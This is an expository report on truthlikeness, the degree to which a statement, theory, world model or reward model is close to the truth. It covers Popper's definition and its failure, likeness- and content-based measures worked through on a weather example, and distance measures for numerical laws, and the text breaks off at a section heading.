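# Measuring how close a learned world model or value model is to the truth

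## Models, their targets and degrees of error

Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is the closeness of a statement or theory to the whole truth about some question. A false statement can have more of it than a true one. Karl Popper gave the first formal definition in the early 1960s, and philosophers have argued over how to define it ever since. Almost any model learned from data is wrong somewhere, so statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed their own measures of how wrong a model is. AI safety researchers need some such measure when they call a system "approximately aligned", meaning roughly that what it pursues is close to what people value.

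### Why true and false are too coarse

The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" and "nine billion" are both wrong answers, but "nine" is much closer to the truth. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), which extends it to true statements: "between seven and nine" is closer to the whole truth than "zero or more". A false statement may even be closer to the whole truth than a true one. Someone who believes the false statement "there are nine planets" is off by one, while someone who knows only the true statement "there are not nine planets" has almost no idea how many there are.

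Philosophers of science needed a notion of closeness to the truth because they wanted to hold that science aims at truth, that it makes progress, and that most of its theories have turned out false and the present ones probably will too. These claims are compatible only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. In *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, Romero (2026) argues more practically that a scientific model usually mixes precise predictions, tolerable approximations, deliberate simplifications such as frictionless surfaces, and plain mistakes, and that calling the model "false" hides these differences. For learned models the label is nearly useless, because it applies to almost all of them and gives an engineer no reason to prefer one to another.

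### World models and value models

A world model is a learned representation that predicts how one state follows from another, including after an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) writes it as a function $f$ that takes the current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next state, often along with a reward. Including the action lets a system work out what would happen if it turned left instead of right. The definition does not specify what counts as a state. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) allows pixels, objects, physical variables, and even rewards and values.

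Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and craft. Dreamer 4 generates the next image from the preceding images and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. In one test, a person played inside the model, with no game running underneath, and tried 16 tasks such as building a wall and riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model that they tested. Dreamer 4 still sometimes blurs or changes items in the player's inventory, and it stays consistent only with the last 9.6 seconds.

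The target is the correct answer that a model is measured against. Here, it is what Minecraft itself would have shown after the same key presses. Fourteen out of sixteen is a coarse measure of distance from that target, since a player can finish the wall even if an inventory item changes shape. Hafner and colleagues also compare generated images with recordings held back from training. This comparison detects the changed item, but it also counts differences that would never matter to a player as errors.

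Some researchers use "world model" in another sense. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define it as a map of the world's current state inside the network, whether or not the network can predict the results of actions. On their account, perfect accuracy does not prove that a network has a world model, because a long enough lookup table of move sequences would predict every tic-tac-toe board without modelling the game.

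A value model is a learned function that scores or ranks outcomes and is meant to match what people value. The best-known kind is the reward model, which developers use to score a language model's replies during training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight of them on 26 million pairs of replies, each pair labelled with the better reply. The training method, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

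$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. The comparisons therefore determine only the gaps between scores, not their overall level, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

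Its target is harder to pin down than Minecraft's next image. The method assumes a hidden true reward that shows itself only through noisy comparisons. In the Skywork case people checked a small part of the labels, and language models supplied or screened the rest, so even the training signal was only partly human judgement. The tests differ too. One of the larger Skywork models scored 93.7 on RewardBench, an older standard test, 75.1 on a test of objective correctness and 70.6 on a test of real human preferences. A single number for "how close this value model is" would have to say close to what. (Whether there is any true answer behind the preferences is a further question.)

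### What a measure can grade

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that a model can resemble its target to different degrees and in different respects. The kind of thing being graded also matters. The division below is a way to organise the material, not an established taxonomy.

| Object | Example | Target | A simple measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement | "There are nine planets" | The complete true answer, eight | Gap between the numbers: 1 |
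| A set of credences | 0.7 on eight planets, 0.3 on nine | 1 on eight, 0 on everything else | Sum of squared gaps: 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| A world model | "After this key press the block breaks" | What the game does | Share of predictions that fail |
| A ranking of outcomes | Reply A above B above C | The order that people's values give | Share of pairs in the wrong order |

Credences are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, describes the first two rows as rival ways to judge how accurate someone is, either by ordering propositions by their closeness to the truth or by scoring the person's probabilities. The two methods can give different results. If the credence of 0.3 moves from nine planets to nine billion, the squared error stays at 0.18, although the belief is plainly worse. Some scoring rules, the formulas that grade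 credences, penalize this change and others don't.

Unlike a statement or a credence, a world model has a user who chooses which of its predictions to rely on. It may predict well for the actions in its training recordings and badly for actions that nobody took. Its errors can also compound, since each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction.

A reward model can score well on pairwise comparisons and still fail to pick the best reply. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, gives each model four replies, one of which is preferred. A model that ranks the preferred reply second gets two of the three comparisons between it and the other replies right, or 67%, but fails to pick the best of four. The benchmark also checks whether the ranking stays the same when the prompt is reworded, a test that a model can fail even when it picks the preferred reply.

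### The weather example

Philosophers test definitions of truthlikeness on a toy case from Pavel Tichý's 1974 paper. The weather is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which gives eight possible states. Suppose the truth is hot, rainy and windy. The simplest distance between two states is the city-block distance, which is the number of these three factors on which they differ.

| Distance from the truth | States |
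|---|---|
| 0 | hot, rainy, windy |
| 1 | cold, rainy, windy; hot, dry, windy; hot, rainy, still |
| 2 | cold, dry, windy; cold, rainy, still; hot, dry, still |
| 3 | cold, dry, still |

City-block distance is a *metric*. It is symmetric, it is zero only between identical states, and going through a third state never makes the distance shorter. The absolute difference between two planet counts is also a metric.

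A *divergence* is a looser notion. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value may change when the two are swapped. The standard example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. Suppose $P$ assigns rain a probability of 1 and $Q$ assigns it one half. Then $D(P \parallel Q)$ is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, while $D(Q \parallel P)$ is infinite, because $P$ assigns a dry day zero probability and $Q$ does not. The direction matters in practice. Hafner and colleagues use this divergence to keep their game-playing agent near the behaviour in the recordings, and they deliberately reversed the original method's direction.

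A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, such as "wear a raincoat if the forecast is rain". A *reward function* gives a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent seeks a high total. For a walker, it might give 10 for staying dry without a coat, 8 for staying dry in one and 0 for getting soaked. *Regret* is the value, by the true standard, that an agent loses by acting on the model instead of acting optimally. On the rainy day, the walker can score at most 8. If the forecast is "hot, dry, windy", the walker leaves the coat at home and scores 0, for a regret of 8. If the forecast is "hot, rainy, still", the walker wears the coat and has a regret of 0. Both forecasts are at distance 1 from the truth, so models that are equally far from the truth can lead to different amounts of regret.

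### Closeness, probability and vagueness

A claim can be close to the truth without being probably true, though the two are easy to confuse. For someone who knows there are eight planets, the claim that there are seven has probability zero, but it is as close to the truth as a false answer can be. The claim that there are zero or more planets is certain, but it is a poor answer to the question of how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* attributes the confusion partly to conflating being true with being *the* truth, the complete answer to an inquiry.

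Grading by probability alone would also reward uninformative statements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* explains, if only truth counts, the best statement to accept is one with probability 1. A tautology always qualifies, so anyone unsure of a claim should retreat to a weaker one. Grading by information alone would ignore whether a statement is true, since "eight planets" and "nine billion planets" are equally precise. A usable measure must count both truth and information, as closeness to the whole truth is meant to do.

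Unlike probability, truthlikeness does not depend on what someone knows. Oddie (1996) points out in *Truthlikeness* that, like truth, it depends on what a theory claims and how the world is. The probability that a language model assigns to a sentence differs from both. According to *Against All Likelihood* (2026), it reflects how often similar sentences occur in the training text, and a high value is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

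Vagueness is different from distance from the truth. Suppose Alan is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is precise and clearly false, but very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is vague and may be true to a high degree, if truth has degrees, but it is further from the whole truth about his height.

### Estimating closeness when the target is unknown

All these examples are unrealistic in one respect, since they state the truth at the start. Critics of truthlikeness argue that a measure of closeness to the truth is useless whether or not we can find out what the truth is. We don't need the measure if we can, and otherwise we can't tell how close our theories are.

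Learning more truths doesn't guarantee that we are getting closer to the whole truth, because adding a truth to a false belief can move us further away. Suppose you believe there are either 7 or 100 planets, and then you learn, correctly, that there are more than 7. You now believe there are 100, which is further from the true number, 8, than your original belief was.

The better answer is to estimate. Nobody can observe a coin's exact tendency to land heads, but after some tosses anyone can estimate it. The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed the same treatment for truthlikeness in 1977. List the possible complete truths $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, work out how truthlike a statement $A$ would be if each were the actual one, and weight each result by the probability of that $C_i$ on the evidence $e$:

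$$\mathbf{E}TL(A \mid e) = \sum_i P(C_i \mid e) \times TL(A \mid C_i)$$

In the weather example, the evidence makes rain and wind certain and gives heat a probability of 0.6. Truthlikeness here is 1 minus a third of the distance from the truth. If a statement leaves several states open, its distance is the average of theirs, which is one of several rival rules. "Hot, rainy, windy" then scores 1 if it is hot and 2/3 if it is cold, so its expected truthlikeness is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.87.

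| Statement | Probability | Expected truthlikeness | Actual truthlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0.6 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Rainy and windy | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hot, rainy, still | 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Any weather at all | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On this measure, the bold guess scores higher than the safe truth whenever heat is more likely than not. Even "hot, rainy, still", which the evidence rules out, scores higher than the tautology.

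The estimate can be misleading if the evidence or the probabilities are. Critics object that it is therefore not objective. Niiniluoto replies in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress* that every claim about what is true depends on evidence in the same way, and that we can ask at most that the estimate approach the correct value as suitable evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* describes such a convergence result, but philosophers have worked it out in detail only for simple logical languages, and it requires that every kind of thing that exists eventually appear in the evidence. The estimate also sums over only the listed possibilities. A forecaster with no term for fog will still get a definite number on a foggy day, with no sign that fog was left out.

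Machine learning researchers can often ease the dilemma by sampling the target. (This comparison is the report's own and does not appear in either literature.) To measure how far Dreamer 4 is from Minecraft, they can run Minecraft, though only in as many situations as they have time to try. For a value model, they can collect more human judgements, but these are the same kind of noisy comparisons that the model learned from. To apply Niiniluoto's formula to a value model, they would have to list the candidates for the true value function and give each a probability.

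## Definitions of closeness to the truth for statements

Niiniluoto's formula for expected truthlikeness uses a number for how close a statement would be to the truth if a given state were the actual one. In the weather example, that number came from averaging distances. Other methods of calculating it were developed in response to the failure of the first formal definition, which Popper published in 1963.

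### Popper's definition

Popper compared theories by what follows from them. The true consequences of a theory $A$ make up its truth content, $A_T$. If $A$ is false it also has false consequences, which make up its falsity content, $A_F$. On Popper's definition, $A$ is at least as close to the truth as $B$ when

$$B_T \subseteq A_T \quad \text{and} \quad A_F \subseteq B_F$$

In words, $A$ has every true consequence that $B$ has, and no false consequence that $B$ lacks. $A$ is closer to the truth than $B$ if it also has a true consequence that $B$ lacks, or lacks a false one that $B$ has.

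The definition gives sensible results for true theories. A true theory has no false consequences, so of two true theories, the one that entails more is closer to the truth. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "hot and rainy" is closer to the truth than "hot", and "hot" is closer than "any weather at all". The complete truth is closer than any other theory.

But Popper needed the definition to work for false theories, because he wanted to say that replacing one refuted theory with another is sometimes progress.

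### Why the definition fails

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. In *Popper on Truthlikeness*, Oddie (1986) cites a parallel result by Harris from 1974 and notes that Hempel proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 but did not publish it.

Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the proof in two halves in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*. For example, let $A$ be "hot, rainy and still", which makes one error, and $B$ be "cold, dry and still", which makes three. Any reasonable definition should put $A$ closer to the truth.

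Suppose $A$ has a true consequence $a$ that $B$ lacks, such as "it is hot". Because $A$ is false, it also has a false consequence $f$, such as "it is still". $A$ then entails "it is hot and still", which is false. $B$ does not entail this conjunction, because $B$ would then also entail "it is hot". So $A$ has a false consequence that $B$ lacks, which Popper's definition forbids.

Suppose instead that $A$ avoids a false consequence $g$ of $B$, such as "it is cold". The sentence "if it is still, then it is cold", or $f \rightarrow g$, is true because in standard logic any conditional with a false first half is true. It follows from $B$, because $B$ entails $g$. It does not follow from $A$, because $A$ entails $f$ and would then entail $g$ as well. So $B$ has a true consequence that $A$ lacks, which the definition also rules out.

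The same argument applies beyond the weather example. Any advantage a false theory has over another theory comes with a disadvantage that prevents it from counting as closer to the truth. A false theory also cannot count as closer to the truth than a true one, because it has false consequences and the true theory has none, even if the true theory is a tautology and gives no information.

Counting true and false consequences instead of comparing sets of them does not help. Three weather factors give 256 statements that differ in meaning, and each complete forecast entails 128 of them. If the forecast is false, 64 of these consequences are true and 64 are false, whether it makes one error or three.

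### Truth content alone

According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper responded that verisimilitude did not need a precise formal definition. He was also tempted by a simpler rule that ignores falsity content and counts $A$ as closer to the truth than $B$ whenever $A$ has all of $B$'s true consequences and some more.

For two false theories, this condition holds exactly when $A$ is logically stronger than $B$. "Cold, dry and still" is therefore closer to the truth than "cold", although it adds two errors. The errors also add true consequences. For instance, "dry" entails "dry or windy", which is true and does not follow from "cold". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same rule makes "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". By this definition, anyone who knows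 that a theory is false could improve it by adding any claim it doesn't already entail, which philosophers call the child's play objection.

Under the simpler rule, false theories can be closer to the truth than a tautology, whose only consequences are other tautologies. But nearly all false theories are then closer, including "cold, dry and still".

Miller and the Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers kept the idea of content and measured it by possible states. They based the distance between two statements on the states that one allows and the other rules out. The forecasts "hot, rainy and still" and "cold, dry and still" each allow one state, and the truth allows a different one. Each forecast therefore disagrees with the truth about two states, so a simple count gives both a distance of 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this problem to an assumption behind every definition of this kind,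 that truthlikeness depends only on whether a statement is true and how much it claims. "Ten planets" and "ten billion planets" are both false and claim about equally much, so no such definition can distinguish them.

### Counting only relevant consequences

Another repair keeps Popper's comparison of consequences but excludes redundant ones. The proof against his definition fails without such consequences, because it relied on two of them. "It is hot and still" only joins two consequences that $A$ already has, so counting it counts them twice. "If it is still, then it is cold" is equivalent to "it is windy or cold", a weaker version of something $B$ already entails.

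Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner first proposed a rule for counting only relevant consequences in 1987. In a weather example, the basic statements are "hot", "rainy", "windy" and their denials. A relevant consequence is a basic statement, or several joined by "or", with no superfluous part. The relevant consequences of "hot, rainy and still" are "hot", "rainy" and "still" (not windy). $A$ is at least as close to the truth as $B$ when $A$'s true relevant consequences together entail $B$'s true ones, and $B$'s false relevant consequences together entail $A$'s false ones.

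The definition ranks "hot and dry" closer to the truth than "dry", because it adds a truth, and "dry" closer than "cold and dry", which adds an error. It also ranks statements containing "or", giving the order "hot or rainy", "cold or dry", "dry", "cold and dry" from closest to furthest. "Cold or dry" is closer than "dry" because both are false and "cold or dry" claims less. Popper's definition leaves most of these pairs unranked.

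The definition still has one of the defects of Popper's. A false theory has at least one false relevant consequence and a tautology has none, so no false theory can beat a tautology. Schurz and Weingartner (2010), in *Zwart and Franssen’s impossibility theorem holds for possible-world-accounts …*, fixed this by giving each relevant consequence a weight and adding the weights up. A true basic statement counts +1 and a false one −1. An "or" of $k$ basic statements, $v$ of them true, counts

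$$\frac{v}{k} \times \frac{(n-k+1)!}{n!}$$

where $n$ is the number of basic factors, here three. If all of its parts are false, it counts as a negative amount, which also shrinks as $k$ grows. "Hot, rainy and still" scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a tautology scores 0. The price is that the sum makes sense only for theories with finitely many relevant consequences. Extending even the unweighted definition from this toy language to the languages of real theories is a separate difficulty.

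*A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (Gustavo Cevolani and Roberto Festa, 2018) builds on an earlier measure that takes the number of true basic statements a theory entails, subtracts the number of false ones and divides by $n$. "Hot, rainy and still" therefore scores (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. This works for theories that only list basic statements, but "hot or rainy" entails no basic statement and scores 0, the same as a tautology. "Cold or dry or still" also scores 0, even though the only possibility it rules out is the truth.

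Their solution is to let a statement support a basic fact partially. Suppose someone knows only that it is hot or rainy. Six of the eight states are still open, and it is hot in four of them. The share of hot states has risen from one half to two thirds, so the statement gives some information in favour of heat. Write $m(b \mid A)$ for the share of $A$'s states in which the basic statement $b$ holds. The score is then equivalent to

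$$vs(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b \text{ true}} \bigl(2\,m(b \mid A) - 1\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over the true basic statements. Each term is 1 if $A$ entails $b$, −1 if $A$ rules it out, and 0 if $A$ leaves its chances at one half. For "hot or rainy", heat and rain contribute 1/3 each and wind contributes nothing, which gives (1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 0.22. "Cold or dry or still" scores −0.14. The new measure separates the two statements and puts them on the correct sides of the tautology.

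### Distance between possible states

In the 1970s, Tichý and the philosopher Risto Hilpinen independently based their definitions on how much possible states resemble the actual state, instead of on a statement's consequences. A statement is close to the truth if the states it allows are close to the actual state. In the weather example, a state's distance from the actual state is again the number of factors on which the two differ.

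This defines closeness to the truth for complete forecasts, which allow a single state. "Hot" allows four states, at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the true state, so we also need a rule for combining these distances into one number. Philosophers call the problem of choosing this rule the extension problem.

Hilpinen compared statements by the distances from the actual state to the nearest and farthest states they allow. The nearest distance shows how close a statement is to being true, and the farthest shows roughly how much it leaves open. One statement is closer to the truth than another if neither of its distances is larger and at least one is smaller. This rule can rank false statements against each other, which Popper's definition could not. But no false statement can be closer to the truth than a tautology here either, because every true statement allows the actual state, at distance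 0, and no false one does. The rule also leaves many pairs of statements unranked.

Numerical measures remove both limitations. The simplest proposal averages the distances from the truth to the nearest and farthest states that the statement allows. Tichý and Oddie average the distances to all the allowed states. Niiniluoto's measure, described in *Approaching probabilistic laws* (Niiniluoto, 2021), combines the minimum distance with a normalised sum of all the distances. Each allowed state adds its distance to the sum, so the measure penalises vagueness more when the statement allows states farther from the truth.

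The table applies all three to seven statements. The distances of all eight states add up to 12, so dividing each sum by 4 puts it on the same scale as the minimum, from 0 to 3. The last column gives the two equal weight: ½ × (minimum + sum/4). Lower numbers mean a statement is closer to the truth.

| Statement | True? | Distances of the states it allows | Closest–farthest average | Plain average | Minimum and sum |
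|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, still | No | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Hot | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hot or dry or windy | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| Hot or dry | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Any weather at all | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Cold | No | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Cold, dry, still | No | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.88 |

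The Stanford Encyclopedia prints averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "not hot", but its sums of 4 and 8, over four states each, yield 1.0 and 2.0. With this correction, its example "hot, rainy, still" only ties with "hot" on the plain average instead of beating it.

The closest–farthest average and the plain average agree on most of these statements, but the closest–farthest average depends only on the extremes. For example, "at most one factor is wrong, or all three are" and "no factor is wrong, or at least two are" both allow the true state and the worst one, so both have a closest–farthest average of 1.5. Their plain averages are 1.2 and 1.8, because the other states allowed by the first statement are all one error away from the truth, while those allowed by the second are all two errors away.

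### Two tests

Popper held that the stronger of two true statements should always be closer to the truth. "Hot or dry" is stronger than "hot or dry or windy" because it rules out everything the longer statement does, plus one more state. The closest–farthest average gives both statements the same distance. The plain average puts the stronger one further from the truth, at 1.50 against 1.43, because the longer statement also allows "cold, rainy, windy", which is only one error from the truth and lowers the average. Niiniluoto's measure always passes this test, because the minimum distance is 0 for every true statement and each additional state increases the sum of distances.

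A good measure should also rank some false theories closer to the truth than a true statement with no content. Otherwise Newton's mechanics, which is false, would be no closer to the truth than a tautology. All three measures meet this requirement, since each ranks "hot, rainy, still" closer to the truth than "any weather at all".

| Definition | Is the stronger of two truths always closer? | Can a false theory beat a tautology? |
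|---|---|---|
| Popper 1963 | Yes | No |
| Relevant consequences, with weights | Yes | Yes |
| Hilpinen's comparison | No, but never further | No |
| Closest–farthest average | No, but never further | Yes |
| Plain average | No | Yes |
| Minimum and sum | Yes | Yes |

Niiniluoto's measure looks best among those based on distance, but it too has a drawback. "Hot, rainy, still" has a distance of 0.63. Weakening it to "hot, and either rainy or windy but not both" raises the distance to 0.75, although each of the two states allowed is exactly one error from the truth. This may seem odd to someone who wants to know only how far off a forecast is, but someone who also cares how informative the forecast is would want the increase.

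The results also depend on the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the measure puts "cold, dry, still" closer to the truth than "cold and dry", even though "cold and dry" makes one error fewer. This is true of the unscaled sums in its table. With the scaled sum and equal weights, "cold, dry, still" is sensibly further from the truth, at 1.88 against 1.63, and the order reverses only if the sum gets more than twice the weight of the minimum. Surprisingly, though, equal weights put "cold or dry or still" furthest from the truth, at 2.00. Approaches based on likeness normally treat total error, here "cold, dry, still", as the worst case, while approaches based on content normally choose the emptiest falsehood.

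It is disputed whether failing Popper's test counts against the plain average. Suppose the true number of planets is eight, and consider the false statements "between 10 and 20", "between 11 and 20" and so on up to "exactly 20". Each is stronger than the one before and, intuitively, further from the truth. Adding "or exactly 8" to each statement makes them all true. Popper's principle then requires each statement in the new series to be closer to the truth than the one before, even though the original statements get further away. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this is incongruous, because the two series differ so little, and that it is a reason to give up the principle.

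The example is good evidence against the principle but weaker evidence for averaging. For the true series, the average distance starts at about 6.4, rises to 8.4 for "8, or between 17 and 20", and falls to 6.0 for "8 or 20". So truthlikeness does not decline steadily through the series under averaging either, and the strongest statement, "8 or 20", comes out closest to the truth.

Philosophers also disagree about how much such examples should count. Tichý tested definitions against judgements about particular cases. Popper and Miller distrusted those judgements and started from general principles, above all the principle that strength is a virtue. Niiniluoto argues for adjusting the judgements and the principles to each other. Schurz and Weingartner consider the extension problem the main defect of the approach. They say there is "apparently no objective way to decide" among the many ways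 of getting from states to statements.

### A consequence measure that is also an average

*A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* proves that Cevolani and Festa's score ranks all statements exactly as the plain average does. This supports the plain average, because the score is defined from a statement's consequences and doesn't use distance between states. In the weather example, the score equals $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}D$, where $D$ is the average distance. For "hot", $D = 1$, and this formula and the calculation from consequences both give 1/3.

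The plain average and the partial-consequence score count the same errors in two ways. The plain average adds up the errors in every state that a statement allows and divides by the number of those states. The partial-consequence score finds, for each factor, the share of those states in which that factor is wrong. Adding up these shares also gives the average number of errors per state.

Cevolani and Festa's score therefore fails Popper's test wherever the average does. They did not expect this, because they had set out to rescue Popper's idea. Their score gives "hot or dry" a 0, because the support for heat, which is true, cancels the support for dryness, which is false. Adding "or windy" adds a little support for another truth and raises the score to 0.05. Schurz and Weingartner's weights put the two statements in the opposite order, with 1/6 for the first and 1/9 for the second. They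 treat a statement with an extra "or" as a diluted version of the original that deserves only a fraction of its credit.

A related dispute is whether weakening a false statement can bring it closer to the truth. "Cold or still" is weaker than "cold", and both are false. On the plain average, the distance falls from 2.00 to 1.83, so the weaker statement counts as closer. Cevolani and Festa defend this result because the weaker statement gives less false information. Niiniluoto argues that it should not count as closer, because it says less and the best state it allows is no better than the best state "cold" allows. On the minimum-and-sum measure, the distance rises from 1.50 to 1.88. Both sides measure the likeness between states in the same way, so likeness alone cannot settle the dispute.

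### Can the approaches be combined?

In 2013 Oddie tried to replace case-by-case argument with general conditions on the step from states to statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* sets out three of them:

- *Uniform distance.* If all the states that a statement allows are at distance $d$ from the truth, so is the statement.
- *Pareto.* Replacing one of the states by another that is at least as close never takes the statement further from the truth.
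- *Difference.* The effect of such a replacement depends on nothing but the distances of the two states and the number of states that the statement allows.

Oddie proved that averaging is the only rule that satisfies all three, or weighted averaging if some states count for more than others.

Strictly speaking, averaging is compatible with Popper's principle that the stronger of two truths is closer to the truth. If every state other than the actual one is at distance 1, a true statement that allows $k$ states has an average distance of $(k-1)/k$. Stronger truths are therefore closer, with "hot" at 0.75 and a tautology at 0.875. But every false statement gets exactly 1, so this measure has the defects that made Popper's definition fail: no false statement is closer to the truth than another false statement or a tautology.

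Even with less extreme distances, the combination implies that no false statement is closer to the truth than a tautology. A short argument shows this for the simple case in which all states count equally. For any state $u$ other than the actual one, the statement "anything but $u$" is true and stronger than a tautology, so Popper's principle requires its average distance to be smaller than the tautology's. Adding $u$ must therefore raise the average, which means that $u$ is further away than the average state. A false statement allows only states other than the actual one, so its average distance is always greater than the tautology's.

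Oddie's result means that anyone who accepts all three conditions must give up either Popper's principle or the idea that a false theory can be better than nothing, and few would give up that idea. Niiniluoto's measure keeps both by violating the uniform distance condition, as the example of the two states one error from the truth showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes that condition as compelling. A defender of Niiniluoto can answer that accepting it already means assuming that the amount of information is irrelevant once the distances are equal, which is the point in dispute.

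Zwart and Franssen (2007), in *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude*, adapted the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting by treating content and likeness as two voters who each rank all theories. They proved that no procedure based on the rankings alone can combine them into one ranking while meeting three requirements. First, a theory ranked above another by both content and likeness must also rank above it in the combined ranking. Second, the combined ranking of two theories must depend only on how content and likeness rank those two (Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives). Third, neither content nor likeness may always determine the result. Any apparent compromise between them therefore in fact lets one of them decide.

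How much Zwart and Franssen's theorem proves depends on how they define content and likeness. They identify the content approach with comparing truth content alone, which excludes Popper's own definition. They require a likeness approach to agree with all of Hilpinen's rankings, which excludes Tichý's averages. The theorem shows that these two particular rankings have no neutral compromise, but it doesn't show that the two ideas are incompatible in general, because it leaves out the best-known example of each.

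Schurz and Weingartner instead argue that the conflict arises because the theorem treats a theory as a set of possible states. If a theory is treated as a collection of relevant consequences, having more true consequences and fewer false ones improves it on both counts. They prove that their weighted score agrees with their comparison of relevant consequences wherever that comparison applies, so a measure can combine the two ideas. But Cevolani and Festa's measure is also built from consequences and still breaks Popper's principle, so the compatibility Schurz and Weingartner found depends on their particular weights as well as on how they represent theories.

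### Numerical laws

Most scientific theories state laws rather than particular facts, as weather forecasts do. Counting still works for simple laws if we count kinds of things instead of weather factors. For example, two properties, being a metal and conducting electricity, divide things into four kinds, and a complete theory specifies which of the four exist. Suppose that every kind exists except non-conducting metals. The theory that all metals and only metals conduct correctly rules out non-conducting metals, but it wrongly rules out conducting non-metals, such as graphite. It disagrees with the truth about one kind in four, so its distance from the truth is 1/4.

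A law that relates quantities, such as the position of a falling stone at each time, gives nothing to count. Niiniluoto treats such a law as a curve and measures the gap between it and the true curve. For two laws $f$ and $g$ the distance is

$$\Delta_p(f,g) = \left(\int |f(x)-g(x)|^p \, dx\right)^{1/p}$$

and the closeness of $f$ to the true law $f^*$ is $1/(1+\Delta_p(f,f^*))$, which is 1 for the true law and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. With $p = 1$ the distance is the area between the curves. With $p = 2$ large gaps count for more than their share, and as $p$ goes to infinity only the largest gap counts.

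The choice of $p$ can reverse a ranking. Let the true law be $f^*(x) = x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. One theory is too high by 0.2 everywhere. Another is exactly right except on a stretch of length 0.01, where it is off by 1. The second theory is much closer by area (0.01 against 0.2) but much further away by the largest gap (1 against 0.2). The appropriate ranking depends on whether an occasional large error matters more than a constant small one, which cannot be settled from the concept of truth.

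A more basic objection is that the formula compares only values. In *Truthlikeness for deterministic and probabilistic laws*, García Lapeña (2021) argues that a law can be accurate and still be wrong about how the system behaves. If the true law is $f^*(x) = x$, then $x + 0.2$ is a straight line with the correct slope but slightly too high, while $x + 0.1\sin(20\pi x)$ oscillates around the true line ten times per unit of $x$.

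| Distance from the true law | $x + 0.2$ | $x + 0.1\sin(20\pi x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Area between the curves ($p = 1$) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Euclidean distance ($p = 2$) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Largest gap ($p = \infty$) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Euclidean distance between the slopes | 0 | 4.44 |

The wiggling law is closer for all these values of $p$, but it implies that the quantity keeps rising and falling, when in fact it rises steadily. García Lapeña therefore makes truthlikeness depend on both accuracy and a second factor, "nomicity", which measures how similar the curves' shapes are by the distance between their derivatives, as in the last row. Niiniluoto accepts that his formula does not reflect similarity of mathematical form.

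The addition handles this example but brings back the problem of weights. Values and slopes have different units, such as metres and metres per second, so combining them requires deciding how much weight to give each. Slopes are also very sensitive to fine detail, so a ripple too small to measure can make the distance between the slopes arbitrarily large if it is rapid enough.

Some laws describe how a system changes over time from any given starting state. Niiniluoto compares two such laws by running both from the same starting state, measuring the distance between the resulting paths, and adding up these distances over all possible starting states. He has laws of nature in mind, but the method would apply directly to a world model that predicts each state from the previous one, since it has the same form. The method would count errors from every starting state equally, including states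 the system never enters.

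## How the choice of vocabulary changes the distance

Every distance in the weather example is a count of errors about heat, rain and wind. If the weather is described in other basic terms, the same forecast can contain a different number of errors. David Miller, who helped to refute Popper's definition, made this objection in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is the most influential argument against basing truthlikeness on the likeness between states.

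### Minnesotan and arizonan weather

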